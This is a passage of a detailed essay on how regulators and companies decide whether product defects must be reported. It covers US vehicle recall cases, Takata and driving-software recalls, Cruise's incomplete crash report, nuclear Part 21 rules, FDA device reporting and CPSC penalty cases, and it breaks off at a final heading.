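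Tetelman's method was close to the FAA's fleet-risk formula, and a similar figure might have kept an aircraft defect from going before the FAA's review board, provided the risk on each flight was also low. The method did not help GM in *Pitman Arms*. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later summarised the rule as a presumption that any defect involving a loss of control poses an unreasonable risk.

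There was good reason to doubt Tetelman's numbers, which make the requirement look wasteful because they imply that GM had to contact the owners of 40,000 cars at least 15 years old to prevent about two injuries. Judge Harold Leventhal, who dissented in part, pointed out that GM was relying largely on how few customers had complained. GM had known early on that an unusual number of arms were failing, and it could have asked its dealers and customers what happened when the arms failed. Leventhal would have let a manufacturer rebut the presumption of danger, but only with adequate data, which he thought it fair to make the manufacturer collect.

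### The X-car brakes

GM won the next major case. In late 1978, test drivers reported that the rear wheels of its forthcoming X-cars locked too early under braking, which can make a car spin. GM formed a task force of about 20 engineers and support staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the task force concluded that single wheels were locking because of overheating in an abusive test, and that this would not happen to customers. It unanimously advised against delaying production, and senior managers accepted its conclusion.

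Customers did complain. GM recalled 47,371 cars in 1981, without conceding a defect, and more in 1983. The government sued to make it recall all 1.1 million of its 1980 X-cars and pay a $4 million fine. The Christian Science Monitor's *US accuses GM of lying about X-car brake defect* (1983) reported that the government had never before sought civil penalties from a carmaker for allegedly giving false information in a defect investigation.

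The suit alleged that GM had determined, or should have determined, that the brakes were dangerous. GM challenged the "should have" claim because the statute refers only to a decision the manufacturer makes. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1983), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held before trial that a manufacturer can't escape its duty by declining to decide whether a known defect affects safety, and that the duty also begins when the company should have decided.

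NHTSA has relied on this reading ever since, and without it a company would benefit from leaving investigations of possible defects unfinished. But the reading is less secure than the rulings in *Wheels* and *Pitman Arms* because it comes from a trial court, and Jackson himself wrote in his 1987 judgment that the government must show that the manufacturer made a good-faith determination that the defect related to safety. He found no defect in the X-cars, so he never had to decide when GM should have recognised one.

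The trial took 113 court days. Twelve drivers described sudden spins, 41 more gave depositions, and the government said it had over 4,000 complaints. It argued that under *Wheels* this many reports proved a defect. GM answered with test data. The two sides had tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars, and the X-cars braked as well as their competitors or better. Nobody found a mechanical cause or reproduced the incidents.

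Jackson ruled for GM, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988). A broken wheel is evidence that something is wrong with the wheel, but any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road. The government therefore had to show that these cars had skidded when sound ones would not have, which drivers couldn't judge while driving. The evidence was strong enough to require GM to respond, but the burden of persuading the court stayed with the government.

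The number of complaints was weaker evidence than it seemed, partly because of NHTSA's own publicity. In January 1983 the agency had given television networks film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast they had received 124 reports about the 611,651 cars that GM had not recalled, or about one for every 4,900 cars. The government reasonably replied to GM's accident statistics that a rare brake fault would not show up among the many crashes that drivers cause, but it had no comparable answer to the brake tests.

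The D.C. Circuit said that complaints alone could prove a defect in another case, and that NHTSA does not always have to supply an engineering explanation. Still, the burden of proof gives a manufacturer bargaining power whenever the driver or the road might have caused the problem. The court described an earlier dispute over Ford transmissions that allegedly slipped from park into reverse. NHTSA had received over 23,000 reports, but it settled without a recall because it expected proving a defect to be very difficult.

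GAO, the audit office of Congress, later looked at 25 defect investigations that NHTSA had closed. NHTSA had closed 21 because it considered the risk too small to pursue, one because it lost an appeal, and three because they resembled the case it had lost. GAO also noted that courts presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, including NHTSA's refusals to open an investigation. A carmaker's decision that a defect is not a safety issue can therefore stand either because NHTSA agrees or because NHTSA doesn't expect to win.

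The agency can settle with a carmaker even after formally finding a defect. In October 1994, NHTSA made an initial decision that GM's C/K pickup trucks, whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame, had a safety-related defect. It later vacated that decision, citing procedural reasons, and published a settlement under which GM paid for safety programmes and did not have to recall the trucks (NHTSA, 1995).

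### Asking to be excused: the Takata inflators

Once a company has admitted a safety-related defect, it can't excuse itself from a recall because it considers the defect minor. It can petition NHTSA to find the defect "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety". The U.S. Code requires the agency to announce the petition in the Federal Register and let any interested person comment before granting it. A grant is therefore the regulator's public finding that the defect is inconsequential. Most grants concern small departures from a safety standard, such as a misprinted label.

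GM tried to use this procedure for a much larger problem. Takata, a Japanese supplier, had made airbag inflators with an ammonium nitrate propellant and no drying agent. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant can burn too fast and burst the metal housing, which sends fragments into the car. By 2020, Takata's inflators had killed more than a dozen people in the United States. Under an agreement with NHTSA, Takata declared successive groups of inflators defective. Under the statute, a defect in a vehicle's original equipment counts as a defect in the vehicle itself, so Takata's declarations bound the carmakers too.

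GM disagreed about its own trucks, and in November 2016 it filed the first of four petitions covering the passenger-side inflators in its large pickups and SUVs from model years 2007 to 2014. It argued that its version of the inflator vented gas better than others, and that the trucks' large cabins and heat-absorbing glass kept it cooler. It estimated that about 67,000 of these airbags had deployed in crashes without a rupture. It also hired the aerospace company Orbital ATK to age inflators artificially and model their future behaviour. The study predicted no ruptures within 30 years, even in the worst conditions.

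NHTSA gave GM extra time to finish the study, had an outside propellant expert review the evidence, and denied the petitions in November 2020. It held that a company seeking to excuse a defect in safety-critical equipment bears a heavy burden of proof, because an exploding inflator can kill the person the airbag should protect. It doubted that artificially ageing a limited sample could predict decades of real use. It also found that the propellant in GM's inflators was degrading, and concluded that after long exposure to heat and humidity they posed the same kind of risk as other recalled Takata inflators.

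The record of 67,000 deployments is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if nothing goes wrong in 67,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 22,000, at 95% confidence. The inflators that deployed were also mostly younger than those still in cars would become, and the danger grows with age, so even a fully accurate record of past deployments would have given GM's engineers little evidence about how the remaining inflators would perform in 2030.

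GM had to recall 5.9 million vehicles in the United States and estimated that replacing the inflators in about 7 million vehicles worldwide would cost $1.2 billion. It said it still considered the recall unjustified but would comply. NHTSA turned down similar requests from Ford and Mazda two months later.

Under this procedure, GM had to prove that its airbags were safe, whereas in the X-car case it had benefited from the government having to prove danger. GM also had to publish enough of its argument for others to challenge it. But its petitions postponed for four years the repair of airbags that the agency eventually judged dangerous, and a company with a weak case may find such a delay reason enough to petition.

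### Recalls of driving software

The old definitions cover driving software fairly easily. Since *Wheels*, a defect can consist entirely of poor performance on the road, so nobody has to find a broken part or an error in the code. Manufacturers can send the repair over the internet, often within days. This makes recalls cheap, and it also makes it easier for a manufacturer to conduct one while denying that anything was wrong.

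In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars even though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The agency had told Tesla that its driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, could break traffic laws at intersections, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane or rolling through a stop sign. Tesla said in its report to the agency that it was acting out of caution. That December, it recalled about 2 million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it again disputed the agency's view.

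These filings are hard to reconcile with the statute, under which the duty to notify depends on the company's own decision that a defect relates to safety, but both sides benefit from them. Owners get a notice and a remedy, and NHTSA avoids a trial in which Tesla could blame inattentive drivers, much as GM blamed drivers and roads in the X-car case. Tesla avoids a formal finding. GM made the same kind of bargain with its trucks in 1969 and its X-cars in 1981. But no court or agency decides what the software should have done, so the next dispute starts without a precedent. It can also be unclear whether the repair works. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the effectiveness of the December update in April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received it.

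A company that runs driverless cars cannot blame a driver for a crash. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating for a year, and Waymo had counted 16 such collisions, none with injuries. Waymo had already updated the whole fleet by the end of December 2024, so the recall required no further repair, but the filing put the defect on the public record and gave NHTSA a basis for checking the remedy.

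In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that might drive past a stopped school bus while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo said it had corrected the software by mid-November, but the district reported further violations after the updates, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The district's bus cameras provided evidence independent of Waymo's account. Regulators rarely have such evidence about software defects, because the company usually holds the only full record of what the car detected and why it acted.

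### What Cruise left out

Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, controlled such a record in October 2023. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also struck her. The robotaxi stopped, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

NHTSA had a standing order that required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, whether or not they suspected a defect. Cruise reported the crash the next day, and again in a fuller report ten days later, but left out the dragging both times. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise had tried to let officials see the dragging for themselves by playing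 the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback, and nobody from the company described what the video showed.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after estimating that a similar crash with a serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The prosecutors charged the company but no individuals.

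Cruise's engineers knew the most important fact within hours, but the company sent NHTSA a description of the crash from which the regulator couldn't tell that there was a defect to assess. The problem was this description, not a flawed analysis that cleared the defect. NHTSA's power to overrule a carmaker is of little use in that situation. The five-day rule doesn't help either, because the five days start only when the company decides, or should have decided, that it has a safety-related defect.

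### The British law on withheld safety information

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it may drive itself on the roads, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. That company must name an individual responsible for the information it gives the authorities, and so must any licensed operator that runs vehicles without a driver.

The Act makes it an offence for the company to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety information it must provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence connected with a death or serious injury. The nominated individual can also be guilty, but has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the offence.

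Under such a law, prosecutors investigating a crash like Cruise's would need to show that the company withheld something relevant to safety, but not that anyone had classified the software as defective. The nominated individual would also have a personal reason to find out what the engineers knew before a report went out. Companies could still appoint someone with the title but little authority, who signs whatever arrives. The due-diligence defence should discourage this somewhat, because a person who never asked questions would struggle to use it. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet decided how much a nominated individual must do.

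## When must a named or qualified person make the decision?

US law leaves the first decision about an aircraft or car defect to the company as a whole, but in the nuclear industry it makes individuals responsible for reporting. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 covers every director and responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns or operates a nuclear facility or supplies its components. Anyone in these posts who obtains information "reasonably indicating" a dangerous defect must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors and radioactive materials. Part 21 of the NRC's regulations, which sets out the details, defines a responsible officer as the president, a vice-president or another individual with executive authority over the regulated work (eCFR, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*).

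The phrase "reasonably indicating" gives a nuclear officer less discretion than the vehicle statute's "good faith" wording gives a carmaker. The officer's duty begins when the information would indicate a dangerous defect to a reasonable person, even if the officer sincerely disagrees.

### Deviations, defects and hazards

Part 21 defines "defect" narrowly. A departure from the technical requirements in a purchase contract is a "deviation". A deviation in a delivered part becomes a defect if an evaluation finds that it could create a "substantial safety hazard". A negative determination in this industry is therefore a finding that a deviation is not a defect.

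A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that causes a "major reduction in the degree of protection" for the public. The NRC (1991) told users of radioactive materials that a flaw qualifies if it could expose a worker to more than 25 rem of radiation within a year, five times the annual US limit for such workers, or expose someone outside the controlled area to 0.5 rem. The agency acknowledged that its requirements were very broad and that applying them took considerable judgement.

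At a power plant, Part 21 covers only "basic components", the parts needed to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down or limit the consequences of an accident. The term also includes safety-related design, testing and consulting services. A firm that sells ordinary industrial parts has no duties under Part 21, but an organisation that tests such a part and accepts it for a safety role must then evaluate deviations and report defects.

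Suppliers have found these rules hard to apply. *Revision 1 to NRC Responses to 10 CFR Part 21* (Cleavenger, 2009) contains the NRC staff's answers to questions from a supplier workshop. One supplier asked whether it had to report a defect it had traced to an isolated incident, and complained that reporting could be costly with more than 50 customers. The staff replied that every defect requires a report to the NRC, though the report can say the incident was isolated.

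### The 60-day clock

Part 21 sets a time limit for each step between finding a deviation and reporting a defect.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Finish the evaluation, or send the NRC an interim report | 60 days from discovery |
| Inform a director or responsible officer of a defect | 5 working days from the end of the evaluation |
| Give the NRC first notice, by fax or telephone | 2 days after the director or officer receives the information |
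| Send the NRC a full written report | 30 days after the director or officer receives the information |

Unlike the deadlines for aircraft and cars, the nuclear deadline runs from discovery, before the firm has reached a conclusion. A firm that is still investigating on day 60 must tell the NRC what it is examining and when it expects to finish. A firm that confirms a defect on day 60 should notify the NRC by about day 69, allowing for a weekend.

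A firm still has some control over the timing. "Discovery" means completing the document that first identifies the deviation, so a firm that is slow with its paperwork gains time. At the workshop, the staff answered a question about a supplier that found during a stock check that two bolts of the wrong steel had left its stores, and needed a month to work out which plant had them. The staff said discovery came when the supplier documented the shipment to that plant. Part 21 also sets no final deadline for an evaluation that runs past 60 days, and the firm states its own completion date in the interim report.

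Under Part 21, staff must inform the director or officer only if the evaluation finds a defect or a breach of NRC rules that involves a substantial safety hazard. The director or officer is responsible for reporting such findings, but no particular person is responsible for deciding that there is nothing to report. A supplier's procedures can therefore allow an engineer to clear a deviation alone.

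The firm must keep every evaluation for at least five years, including those that cleared a deviation, and let NRC inspectors read them. Inspectors can then check negative determinations that were never reported to the NRC. But five years is short for equipment with a long life. Boeing's missing analysis of the MD-11 bearing was 23 years old when the engine came off, and a nuclear supplier could lawfully have thrown away a record that old.

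### When a supplier cannot judge the hazard

A supplier often knows what is wrong with its part but not what the part does in the plant. For example, a relay maker might know that a batch of relays closes a fraction of a second late, but only the plant's engineers can say whether that delay would stop an emergency pump from starting.

Under Part 21, a supplier that determines it lacks the capability to evaluate a deviation must inform its purchasers or the affected plants within five working days so that they can evaluate it. The supplier can't first use up its 60 days for evaluation. Cleavenger records the staff's answer that the five days start as soon as the supplier makes that determination. A supplier that is able to evaluate the deviation may not avoid doing so by notifying its customers.

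Under this rule, customers learn of the deviation before anybody has decided whether it is harmless, so they can ask what it would do in their own equipment. Boeing's letters to MD-11 operators left out the cracked lug, so airlines had no chance to ask about it.

The rule's most serious limit is that the supplier judges its own competence. In 2007 Boeing believed it could assess the bearing, so an aviation version of the rule would not have made it tell the airlines about the lug. The warning also moves only one step at a time, because a subcontractor has to inform the contractor that bought the part, but not the plant or the NRC. The contractor then has to evaluate the deviation or pass it on, so with several firms in the chain, the plant may wait a long time to hear. If the contractor has gone out of business, the NRC strongly encourages the subcontractor to contact the agency, but doesn't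 require it.

Early on, one software supplier argued that Part 21 did not apply to it because it could not evaluate how customers used its program. The NRC staff answered that a supplier that refuses Part 21 cannot sell its product as a basic component. A software supplier that accepts Part 21 but can't assess the effect of a deviation meets its duty by telling its customers within the five-day limit.

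### The teletherapy timer

In 1991, the NRC described a case involving a supplier of teletherapy units, machines that treat cancer by aiming radiation from a radioactive source at the patient. The company discovered a failure in a timer, which controls how long the exposure lasts. It evaluated the failure and determined that the timer needed replacing, but did not consider whether the failure could create a substantial safety hazard. As a result, nobody informed a director or responsible officer, and the NRC received no report. The agency later determined that the timer contained a defect.

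The company had acted on its own engineering finding but had skipped the legal classification. The NRC partly blamed the lack of a procedure for evaluating deviations. In a second case, a maker of industrial radiography equipment learned that a radioactive source had separated from its drive cable. It recalled the defective source but did not report the defect to the NRC, and had no procedure for deciding whether to report.

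Even after a part is replaced, the legal question matters to anyone else who has the same part, though it can seem moot to the people doing the work. The NRC collects these reports partly to find out whether a defect is generic. If a company fixes its own customers' machines without reporting the defect, the NRC has no chance to check similar equipment from other firms.

### The officer's penalty

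A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give the required notice faces a personal civil penalty. The Atomic Energy Act sets the maximum at $100,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Wilfully violating most provisions of Part 21 can also be a crime. An officer may ask someone else to send the notice but remains responsible for it.

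The words "knowingly and consciously" protect an officer whom nobody told about a defect. In the timer case, the information never reached anyone who could have faced the penalty because the evaluation was missing. The NRC can still take action against the firm for having no procedure. Part 21 also requires firms to post the law, the regulations and their own reporting procedures where the work takes place, which helps an employee who suspects a defect find out whom to tell.

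The personal duty remained in place after the changes of early 2026. In March the NRC amended Part 21 to cover plants licensed under its new Part 53, a framework for commercial reactors, which need not use light-water technology. The NRC lists 29 April as the effective date. eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* shows that the 60-day, five-day, two-day and 30-day limits were all still in force in July.

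A May 2026 proposal, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), could change more by creating a separate Part 57 for small, low-risk reactors. Part 57 would have its own rules on evaluating and reporting defects, but applicants could define terms such as "basic component" and "safety-related". A deviation must be evaluated only if the part is a basic component, so under a narrow definition some deviations would never have to be evaluated. The NRC would presumably examine the definitions when it reviewed the application. An executive order gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rule. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would apply to existing plants too.

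### Who is "qualified to make a medical judgment"?

Under American medical device rules, a company's decision not to report a problem depends on a qualified person's judgment. A manufacturer must normally report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again.

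Under 21 CFR 803.20, the manufacturer need not report if it has information that would lead a person "qualified to make a medical judgment" to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm, or that the malfunction would be unlikely to cause serious harm if it recurred. Such judgements are hard to avoid with medical devices. For example, people with implanted defibrillators already have heart disease, and some will die while their device is working properly.

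The rule lists physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples of qualified people. It doesn't match the profession to the question, although a cardiologist and a risk manager could notice quite different things about the same death. It also doesn't require the person to work outside the company. But the company must keep the information the person used, so an FDA inspector can later ask whether the conclusion was reasonable.

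A second rule, 21 CFR 806.20, covers repairs. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days. If it decides that a correction doesn't need a report, it must write down why, including its conclusions and any follow-up, and a designated person must review and evaluate this justification. The company must keep the record until two years after the end of the device's expected life.

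That retention period suits long-lived products much better than the NRC's five years. The rule also directly addresses the mistake in the timer case, because a company that replaces a part has to explain in writing why the replacement needed no report. This explanation comes close to a certificate that a defect is not a safety issue, though the company files it internally. But only a correction or removal triggers the rule, so a company that leaves a defect alone doesn't have to write one.

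### St. Jude Medical's batteries

St. Jude Medical made implantable defibrillators, which shock a patient's heart back into rhythm when it starts beating dangerously. In some of them, clusters of lithium formed inside the battery and caused a short circuit. The battery could then run out within days of the first low-battery alert, instead of the roughly three months doctors expected, leaving the device unable to deliver a shock.

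In October 2016 the FDA announced that 841 of the 398,740 devices sold worldwide, about 0.2%, had come back to the company with this problem, and that two patients had died. The true share was probably higher, since not every failed device goes back to its maker.

The FDA inspected a St. Jude plant in California in February 2017, shortly after Abbott bought the company, and sent a warning letter that April. In its risk evaluations, St. Jude had counted only the cases in which it had confirmed that lithium clusters drained the battery. The FDA objected that leaving out cases with an unsettled cause made the hazard look rarer than it was.

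Suppose 20 in 100,000 medical device batteries fail early, and the company can prove the cause in five. If it counts only those five, its estimate could be as low as a quarter of the true risk. The other 15 may have failed for different reasons, but the company doesn't know that, and if it leaves them out, it treats lack of proof as evidence of safety. An engineer looking for the cause has good reason to separate confirmed cases from the rest, but someone estimating how many patients are in danger should include at least some of the uncertain ones.

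The FDA also found that St. Jude had not told its own senior managers and medical advisers about a patient's death in 2014 linked to the battery problem. Even a well-qualified doctor on such a panel could not consider that death in making a medical judgement without being told about it.

The FDA based these criticisms on its quality-system rules, not on section 803.20, so the letter doesn't show that St. Jude misused the medical-judgement exemption. The US Department of Justice later alleged that St. Jude had made the same omission when dealing with the FDA. In late 2014, the company asked the FDA to approve a design change that would stop the clusters from draining the battery, and told the agency there had been no reports of serious injury, permanent harm or death. According to the department, St. Jude already knew of one death and two serious injuries, and kept selling devices with the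 old design until October 2016. St. Jude paid $27 million in 2021 to settle the claims, so no court ruled on them.

### Named roles in Europe and England

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires each manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person must ensure that the company checks devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors devices in use and reports serious incidents. A small company may use an outside expert who is permanently available to it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the requirements for the role.

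The compliance officer oversees the reporting system and need not judge each incident. Someone with a law degree and a year of suitable experience can hold the post, but would have to rely on engineers and doctors for most technical questions. The job is more like the nuclear officer's than that of the person who makes a medical judgement, but it covers the company's monitoring as well as its reports, so a compliance officer who learns of no incidents has a reason to ask whether the monitoring works.

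In England's National Health Service (NHS), a standard called DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a suitably experienced clinician who is currently registered with a professional body and understands risk management. The manufacturer logs the ways its software could harm patients and writes a safety case to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable. The clinical safety officer approves the safety case. The same process applies to AI tools, and NHS England's 2025 guidance requires compliance with the standard for AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations.

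The officer's approval is a positive statement about the whole product, so any later decision that a flaw is harmless must be consistent with a document that already has a clinician's name on it. If an AI scribe starts leaving drug allergies out of its notes, the officer can check whether the assumptions about missing information in the safety case still hold.

### Qualification, independence, data and liability

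The table compares what the rules require for the four roles and for the person who reviews unreported corrections, though a company can require more.

| Role | Qualification | Independence | Access to data | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear director or responsible officer | Executive authority; no technical training | Not required | Staff must pass on every defect they confirm | Civil penalty for knowing silence; criminal penalties for wilful violations |
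| US person making a medical judgement | Physician, nurse, risk manager, biomedical engineer or similar | Not required | Whatever the company provides, which it must then keep on file | None specific to the role |
| US reviewer of an unreported correction | None stated | Not required | The written justification and the record of the event | None specific to the role |
| EU person responsible for regulatory compliance | Relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | The company may not penalise the person for doing the job properly | No express right, but must ensure that the company monitors its devices | Left to national law |
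| English clinical safety officer | Registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management | Not required; the manufacturer makes the appointment | The hazard log and the safety case | None in the standard, but a professional regulator can act against the clinician's registration |

The rules on independence are the weakest. According to Cleavenger, the NRC staff see no conflict when the responsible officer at a small nuclear supplier is also the technical expert who evaluates the deviation. The EU rule protects the compliance officer from retaliation but leaves them on the manufacturer's payroll. None of these people has the separate funding and reporting line that NASA gives its technical authorities, the engineers who check its projects.

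Professional registration may give the English officer a stronger reason to ask questions than the American nuclear penalty does. The nuclear penalty requires knowledge, so an officer who never hears about a problem is legally safer. A medical or nursing regulator can examine whether a clinician acted competently, and approving a safety case without asking about known incidents would be hard to defend. This is an inference from how professional discipline generally works, since the standard itself sets no penalty.

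Better qualifications would have done little to help St. Jude's medical advisers, because nobody had told them about the death. Part 21 requires staff to send information upwards, but only after they have concluded that a defect exists, which is too late to catch a mistaken finding that there is no defect. The English system brings in a second reader before anyone reaches that conclusion. An NHS organisation that deploys health software must follow a companion standard, DCB0160, which requires it to appoint its own clinical safety officer and write its own safety case, drawing on the manufacturer's. This officer works for the hospital and knows how its wards use the software, so they can question a risk that the manufacturer has called acceptable, provided the manufacturer recorded it.

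## When must a company report before it has decided, and who is punished for silence?

The rules for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants mostly give a company time to decide whether a defect is dangerous before it has to report it. A carmaker has to report a defect once it has decided in good faith that the defect is dangerous, and a nuclear supplier that is still investigating has to send its regulator an interim report only after 60 days. American law on consumer products, such as toys and kitchen appliances, requires a report earlier, often while the company is still unsure.

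Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires firms that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" when what they know "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of their products has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". This means a substantial risk of injury to the public. Firms must also report a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

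### How much information is enough?

Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019), a firm first considers whether its information reasonably suggests a defect. The agency uses "defect" broadly, so a product made exactly as designed can still be defective if the design creates a risk of injury, as with a kite made of conductive material that could catch on a power line. A garage fan that fails to clear carbon monoxide is defective even if nobody knows why it fails. A knife's sharpness is not a defect, because a knife must be sharp to be useful.

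The firm then considers whether the defect could create a substantial hazard, given the pattern of failures, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. Even one defective product can be enough if the possible injury is serious. A firm rarely knows the extent of the danger when a defect first appears, so the agency urges firms to report when in doubt.

Suppose a company's engineers see a one-in-five chance that a burnt plug on a heater came from a design flaw that could start house fires. They could honestly conclude that the heater is probably fine. A carmaker that reached the same conclusion about a car could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone, but the heater company would probably have to report.

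### Deadlines and staff knowledge

"Immediately" means within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If the information isn't clearly reportable, the firm may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the CPSC treats the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found, unless the firm shows it reasonably needed longer. If the evidence becomes strong enough on the third day, the 24 hours start then. The aviation rule also allows 24 hours but sets no such limit on the investigation.

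A firm also can't excuse its silence by saying its managers didn't know. The CPSC treats a firm as knowing something once the information reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. It normally allows at most five working days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person in charge of reporting. A firm that used all the periods allowed would report within about 16 working days of the first complaint. By this standard, Boeing would have known about the cracked MD-11 lug in 2007 as soon as its repair staff did, whatever anyone told its safety review board.

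The rule is stricter still when a firm has information that a defect may have contributed to a death or grievous injury. The firm must report it unless it has investigated and determined that the information isn't reportable. The chief executive should sign the written report or file a document with the CPSC naming someone else to sign. The agency therefore knows who is responsible for each report it receives, but it doesn't know who made the decision when a firm chooses not to report.

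### Who makes the final judgement?

Reporting is not an admission, and a firm that reports can explicitly deny that its product is defective or dangerous. CPSC staff then use the firm's information and anything else they have to make a preliminary determination of whether a substantial product hazard exists. If the firm contests the case in formal proceedings, the commissioners decide. If staff see no such hazard, they may tell the firm that it has met its reporting duty, but new evidence would require a new report.

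This moves the decision about danger from the company to the regulator. The company decides only whether a reasonable person could conclude from the evidence that the product might be dangerous, and a court can later review that decision based on what the company knew.

The public may not learn about a defect in a product that the CPSC clears, just as it may not learn about one that the company clears itself. Part 1115 provides for the staff's preliminary finding to become public, even when it clears the product. But section 6(b)(5) of the Act generally prevents the agency from disclosing what a firm has submitted under section 15(b), unless an exception applies, such as a formal complaint, a settlement or the firm's consent.

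### The exploding juicers

Mirama Enterprises, trading as Aroma Housewares, sold between 30,000 and 40,000 electric juicers in the United States. Twenty-three customers complained about failures, and some said their juicers had exploded and thrown pieces of plastic and sharp metal across the room. One woman spent a night in hospital and suffered permanent damage to her hand and arm. Aroma tested the juicers, couldn't reproduce the fault and reported nothing to the CPSC, which heard about the failures from customers.

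On appeal, Aroma accepted that it had broken the law but disputed its $300,000 penalty. It argued that it had committed at most 23 violations, one for each juicer a customer had complained about, and that the government had to prove the juicers were defective.

The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in *United States v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc.* (Kozinski, 2004). Nobody would use an exploded juicer again, so the complaints mattered for what they revealed about the other juicers. Each unit that Aroma had sold or offered for sale was therefore a separate offence. The government also didn't have to prove a defect, because reports exist to let the CPSC find out whether there is one.

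In the X-car case, GM won partly because nobody could reproduce the skids drivers described. Aroma couldn't reproduce its customers' accidents either, but it lost because the court had to decide only whether the company should have reported the complaints.

The penalty was one-fifth of the maximum, or between $7.50 and $10 per juicer. At the time, a firm could owe $6,000 for each unreported unit, up to $1.5 million for a related series of violations, so 250 units were enough to reach the cap. Counting every unit therefore exposes most sellers of mass-market goods to the maximum penalty, but the cap limits how much that matters to a large company.

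### The coffee pot handles

Spectrum Brands waited much longer to report that the plastic handles on the glass carafes of some Black & Decker coffeemakers could break while someone was pouring. Its subsidiary Applica sold about 159,000 of these coffeemakers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016) gives a detailed chronology. In March 2009, an Applica engineer examined a broken carafe and suggested that thin material, a weak screw mounting and brittle plastic might be the cause. Applica ordered a stronger handle, called the change mandatory and had its Chinese manufacturer scrap the remaining old stock, but it kept selling the old carafes it already had.

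By May 2009, Applica had received at least 60 reports of broken handles, including four burns. By the end of 2010 it had over 1,000, including 49 that involved burns or cuts. The CPSC had also forwarded eight complaints from consumers, each time reminding Applica of its duty to report. Spectrum reported in April 2012, a month after customers filed a class action. By then it knew of about 1,600 broken handles.

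Like the maker of the teletherapy timer, Applica had found a defect and designed a repair without reporting it. Spectrum argued in court that the defect had never been a substantial product hazard, and that the CPSC was already adequately informed because the agency itself had forwarded some of the complaints. The second argument had little chance, because an agency with eight complaints doesn't know that the company has a thousand more or that its engineers have already redesigned the part. Under Part 1115, the CPSC is "adequately informed" only when it has received the information a report requires, as far as the firm can reasonably supply it, or has told the firm that it knows enough.

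The trial court held that Spectrum should have reported by June 2010 at the latest, and perhaps as early as May 2009. It imposed a penalty of about $1.9 million for the late report and for selling more than 600 coffeemakers after the recall. The government had put the maximum penalty at $30.3 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Spectrum Brands* (2017).

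Spectrum then argued on appeal that the government had missed its five-year deadline to sue, which Spectrum said ran from when the company first had to report. If that was May 2009, the June 2015 suit was more than a year late. Rovner (2019) rejected the argument for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc*. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2019), the violation continued until Spectrum reported in 2012, and the five years began only then.

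Under Spectrum's reading, a company that had missed the deadline would have had a reason to stay silent for five years and escape the penalty. The Seventh Circuit also upheld an order requiring Spectrum to follow its new compliance procedures and hire an independent consultant to suggest improvements.

### Prison for two importers

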